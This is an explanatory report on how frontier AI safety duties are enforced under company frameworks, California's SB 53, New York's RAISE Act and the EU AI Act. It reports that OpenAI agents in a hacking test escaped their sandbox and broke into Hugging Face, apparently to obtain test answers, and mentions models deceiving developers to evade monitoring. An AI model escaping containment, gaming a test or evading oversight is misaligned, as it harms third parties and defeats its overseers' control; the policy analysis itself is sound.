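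Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from the companies. In 2024 Anthropic reported several instances where it had not met the full letter of its first policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one area, failed to design its tests to establish the required safety margin. It judged that these lapses created minimal risk at most. The disclosure was candid and the lapses look minor, but Anthropic resolved part of its non-compliance by changing the rules. Its new policy doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin.

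Under Anthropic's current policy, an outside firm reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees can read the full, unredacted risk reports. Until July, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to read them. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information relevant to the risks had become too sensitive to share so widely.

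Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report's substance only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information, but they cannot block a release. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment, because no established organizations do this kind of work.

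OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment and can talk to employees, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This access should give them much better evidence than a published system card could.

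Such access would help explain OpenAI's most prominent decision. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. To tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard, outsiders would need to see both models' test results and the standard OpenAI applied to each.

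## Which requirements on frontier AI are legally binding

Since January 2026, California has required OpenAI to publish the safety framework behind its release decisions and to follow it. New York will require the same from January 2027, and the European Union imposes its own duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. No law required GPT-6.2 Astra to reach a particular score before OpenAI could release it.

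These laws can require a developer to publish information, report to the government, follow its own framework, or meet a technical standard written by others. Only the last would stop the developer from deciding for itself what counts as safe, and lawmakers have mostly not required it.

| Duty | California, since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 | European Union, enforceable since August 2026 |
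| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | A summary of the training data |
| Report | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents, and answers to regulators' questions |
| Follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
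| Meet an outside technical standard | No | No | No fixed pass mark |

### What California's SB 53 demands

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts toward the total, so the law would cover a company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law applies its heaviest duties to companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

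Each of these large developers must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't specify any thresholds or tests, so a company could choose a very high threshold and still comply.

But the company must then follow the framework it wrote. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The company may rewrite its framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore loosen a promise for its next model, but since 2026 it can no longer use a rewrite to excuse a release that broke the promise in force at the time.

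The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one of a few specified ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon. The definition does not cover slightly unfair treatment by a model, even if it affects millions of people.

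A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to stop a release. Outsiders will also struggle to detect violations. The law protects employees who report them, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

The legislature noted that such frameworks were already an industry practice among the major developers. This supports the view that principles are an early stage of law. Anthropic had published its first framework only two years before the governor signed SB 53. But lawmakers also let each company keep writing its own rules. The think tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) defends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need.

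### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February, was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

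The Midas Project thought that a High rating for cybersecurity was enough to trigger the clause. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

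Under OpenAI's reading, the outcome depends on whether the model had that autonomy. The company concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgment that the model did not, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity in them.

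The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. So the dispute shows what one can argue under SB 53, but not how a court would decide.

A company that must follow its own framework has a reason to write it loosely, because an ambiguous clause is easier to defend than a clear one. The company can also conveniently clarify a clause in the same document that announces the release. If courts accepted such clarifications, the framework would do little to constrain the model. Before 2026, OpenAI's reading of its own framework would have been final, but now the attorney general can ask a judge to reject it. This gives someone outside the company the authority to interpret the text, which critics found missing from most AI charters.

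### Why the attack on Hugging Face required no report

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

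OpenAI itself announced the incident. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, but the attack didn't clearly fit any part of the definition.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Did the attack qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the known damage was far too small |
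| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Debatable |

California's AI law excludes deception by a model only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not have protected the company if the agents deceived it along the way. But the state would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

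The larger problem is that most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. An AI system can break into a company and read private data without physically harming anyone. This requirement leaves a serious gap in a law meant to give early warning, because regulators would want to know about the first escape from a test environment long before one hurts anyone.

Even if the law had required a report, the public might have learned less from it than from OpenAI's announcement. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish only a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information.

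On August 21, OpenAI asked California to tighten SB 53, the state's AI law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Under the proposal, the law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

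This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring an injury. But it seems to leave out attacks on a developer's own computers, which can matter just as much if those computers run the monitoring. It might also leave out cases where an agent disables another company's service without threatening any confidential data.

OpenAI had not supported SB 53 before the governor signed it. A year before the new request, OpenAI had asked the governor to treat a company as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The final law has a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the standard is at least substantially equivalent.

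Some observers suspected that OpenAI was using the request to advertise the power of its unreleased models. Hugging Face's chief executive had also called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier. Still, the proposal would have imposed a duty that OpenAI had just shown it might trigger. It would also have bound competitors that had disclosed nothing, which is both a benefit to OpenAI and a good reason for the rule.

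California's legislative session was nearly over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. The law's yearly review may not fix the problem either. State officials must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and the developers the law covers, but they don't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two older laws in its caption. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares.

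The suit doesn't appear to include a separate claim under SB 53. Its caption does not name SB 53, and the state requests penalties of $2,500 per violation under the older Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The state could still rely on SB 53 in its argument, because a business practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

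Bonta may have had good reasons to choose the older laws. SB 53 sets fines for breaking its safety rules, whereas the older laws let a judge order a company to change how it operates. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident. The legislature allowed this approach by providing that SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws.

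Under the deception claim, a court can hold OpenAI to its public assurances. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If so, the assurances misled customers and the public. The court would not need a law requiring a secure test environment, because it could judge OpenAI against the company's own claim to have one.

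A vague promise to "take safety seriously" is hard to prove false, while a claim of constant oversight can be checked against the company's logs. Lawyers may therefore advise AI companies to promise less. SB 53 makes that harder by requiring large developers to publish a framework. The two laws could work well together, because the older one penalizes companies if the statements SB 53 requires are deceptive.

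The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so it would be useful against a developer that had made none. The state argues that anyone with a computer connected to the internet has to bear the cost of protection against OpenAI's experiments. This stretches the idea of a nuisance, since the attack at the center of the case hit one company and exposed a small number of datasets. The state answers that there were many more incidents, alleging that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27.

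If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities in the suit would face $400,000 in total penalties (2 × 80 × $2,500). A court could count far more violations, for example one for each person who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties or the loss of profits, because it would constrain development directly.

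OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding details from investigators. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

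California also has legal power over OpenAI that it lacks over other developers. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Attorney General Rob Bonta that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI can rewrite its framework alone, but would need the state's consent to change the agreement.

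### New York's law and the release ban it lost

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but is somewhat stricter. The framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Penalties for later violations rise to $3 million. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred, so it can't delay the report by continuing to investigate.

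The shorter deadline would not have helped with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York also makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York's incident reports are also exempt from public records law.

The RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The statement covers matters such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could meet this requirement and still release a dangerous model.

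An earlier version of the act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the text kept by CounselStack. The legislature later repealed that version and replaced it with the present one. 張 (2026) reports in the Chinese-language article *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had lobbied against the bill for a year.

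The old wording was vague, and courts would have had few precedents for applying it to AI models, but the ban would still have given New York a standard that no company could rewrite. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for some models before release, then signed SB 53 the next year. In both states, rules about what a company publishes and reports proved easier to enact than rules about the model itself.

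New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new enforcement team in the attorney general's office. The act gives injured people no right to sue under it, so only officials can enforce it.

Governor Kathy Hochul has suggested that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That may take another law, because the act lets the new oversight office write rules to implement its provisions and consider further duties to report or publish, and requiring a switch that shuts down a model fits neither power.

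Illinois may go further in one respect. Its frontier AI law, which starts in 2027, covers development as well as deployment and adds yearly outside audits, according to 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis. An auditor could find that a company had not followed its framework, but the company would still write that framework itself.

### Europe's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarize the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American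 threshold.

A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Regulators can use the code as a common text for comparing companies, which the American states don't have. But its safety chapter lets a company define and justify the level of risk it will accept.

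The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now has four main powers, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

- It can demand documents and information. A company that refuses, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine for that alone.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the model and its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
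- It can order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

A recall order is the clearest way any of these laws could stop a deployment over a company's objections. A Commission spokesperson raised the possibility in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, but as far as is known, the Commission has so far only asked companies questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in August. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

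Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those break-ins. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An agent that escapes during a test may therefore fall outside the Act's duties, and there is nothing to recall if the company never released the model. The exclusion might not settle the OpenAI case, because the company attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol combined with "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol, at least, was already on the market.

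The definition of an incident in California's law has a similar weakness, but the law does cover internal use in other ways. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both laws focus mostly on release, which made sense when people assumed that a model could harm outsiders only after they had access to it.

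Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor developers and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. These additions may matter as much as the office's legal powers, because it can only question a company about incidents it knows of.

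### Whether Washington could cancel the state laws

張 reported in November 2026 that the United States has no federal law with general rules for private AI systems. The state laws are therefore the main American rules that specifically cover frontier development. The Trump administration has tried to stop them, and The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes an executive order that the president signed in December 2025. Such an order can't repeal a state law, though, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

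Congress could override the states. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Depending on its final wording, it might suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A single national standard would spare companies from following several similar laws, and it could be stricter than any of them. OpenAI now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards. But if Congress overrode the states without imposing comparable duties, companies could again ignore their own frameworks without risking a fine under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

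SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. A military contract could therefore override some of the state's requirements without a vote in Congress.

### From principle to requirement

AI charters commonly endorse safety, security, transparency, fairness and human oversight. The table gives the nearest binding requirement on frontier models for each.

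| Principle | Nearest binding requirement | How officials can test it | Who enforces it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Assess and reduce systemic risks (EU); follow the published framework (California, and New York from 2027) | Evaluate the model, or compare the company's conduct with its framework | AI Office; state attorneys general | A maximum acceptable risk |
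| Security | Protect models with systemic risk against cyberattacks (EU); follow the framework's practices for securing weights (the states) | Examine documents and security practices | AI Office; state attorneys general | A required level of protection, and clear rules for containing models during tests |
| Transparency | Publish a framework and a report on each new model (the states) | Check the company's website, then compare its statements with internal records | State attorneys general | Redacted information and most details of incidents |
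| Fairness | Assess and reduce systemic threats to fundamental rights (EU) | Review the company's risk assessment | AI Office | Any limit on differences between groups |
| Human oversight | Address the risk of losing control (EU); follow the framework on models that get around oversight (the states) | Review assessments and monitoring records | AI Office; state attorneys general | A person who must approve risky actions, and a compulsory off switch |

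The clearest duties concern transparency, because an official can check some of them in minutes, for example by looking for a framework on the company's website. Revenue, computing power and a 72-hour deadline are similarly easy to verify, and legislators could agree on them without first agreeing on how safe a model should be. The major developers already published frameworks, so the new duty required little more of them.

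Fairness is harder to write into these laws because people dispute its meaning and because a general-purpose model has many uses. The same model can draft a letter, rank job applicants or explain a diagnosis, and it may treat people equally in one task but not in another. A risk score, by contrast, has one use, so a court can compare its error rates for two groups once someone has chosen a measure. European lawmakers therefore put most of their rules on bias into the postponed duties for particular high-risk uses, such as hiring.

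A property that is easy to measure can be a poor indicator of danger. A model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations may be more capable than an older one trained with more, and a company that meets every reporting deadline may have nothing to report because the definition of an incident is too narrow. When officials can check a duty only by reading documents, a company may also appear to comply without changing its practices.

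Containment during tests is probably the easiest of the missing technical standards to write. There is no dispute about values to settle first, because companies, regulators and potential victims all want the agents to stay contained. A regulator could require a developer to cut off internet access by default, have an outside team try to escape the test environment, and keep a person on call who can stop the test. Passing would show only that this team had failed to escape. A more capable model might succeed, so the developer would have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models.

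A limit on how much a model may help someone make a weapon would be much harder to set, because nobody can safely run the full experiment. Developers rely on partial tests and expert judgment instead. In October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise the New York City Council that they would automatically block a model that had not passed independent safety tests. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them to block such a model, and a law that did would have to specify which tests count.
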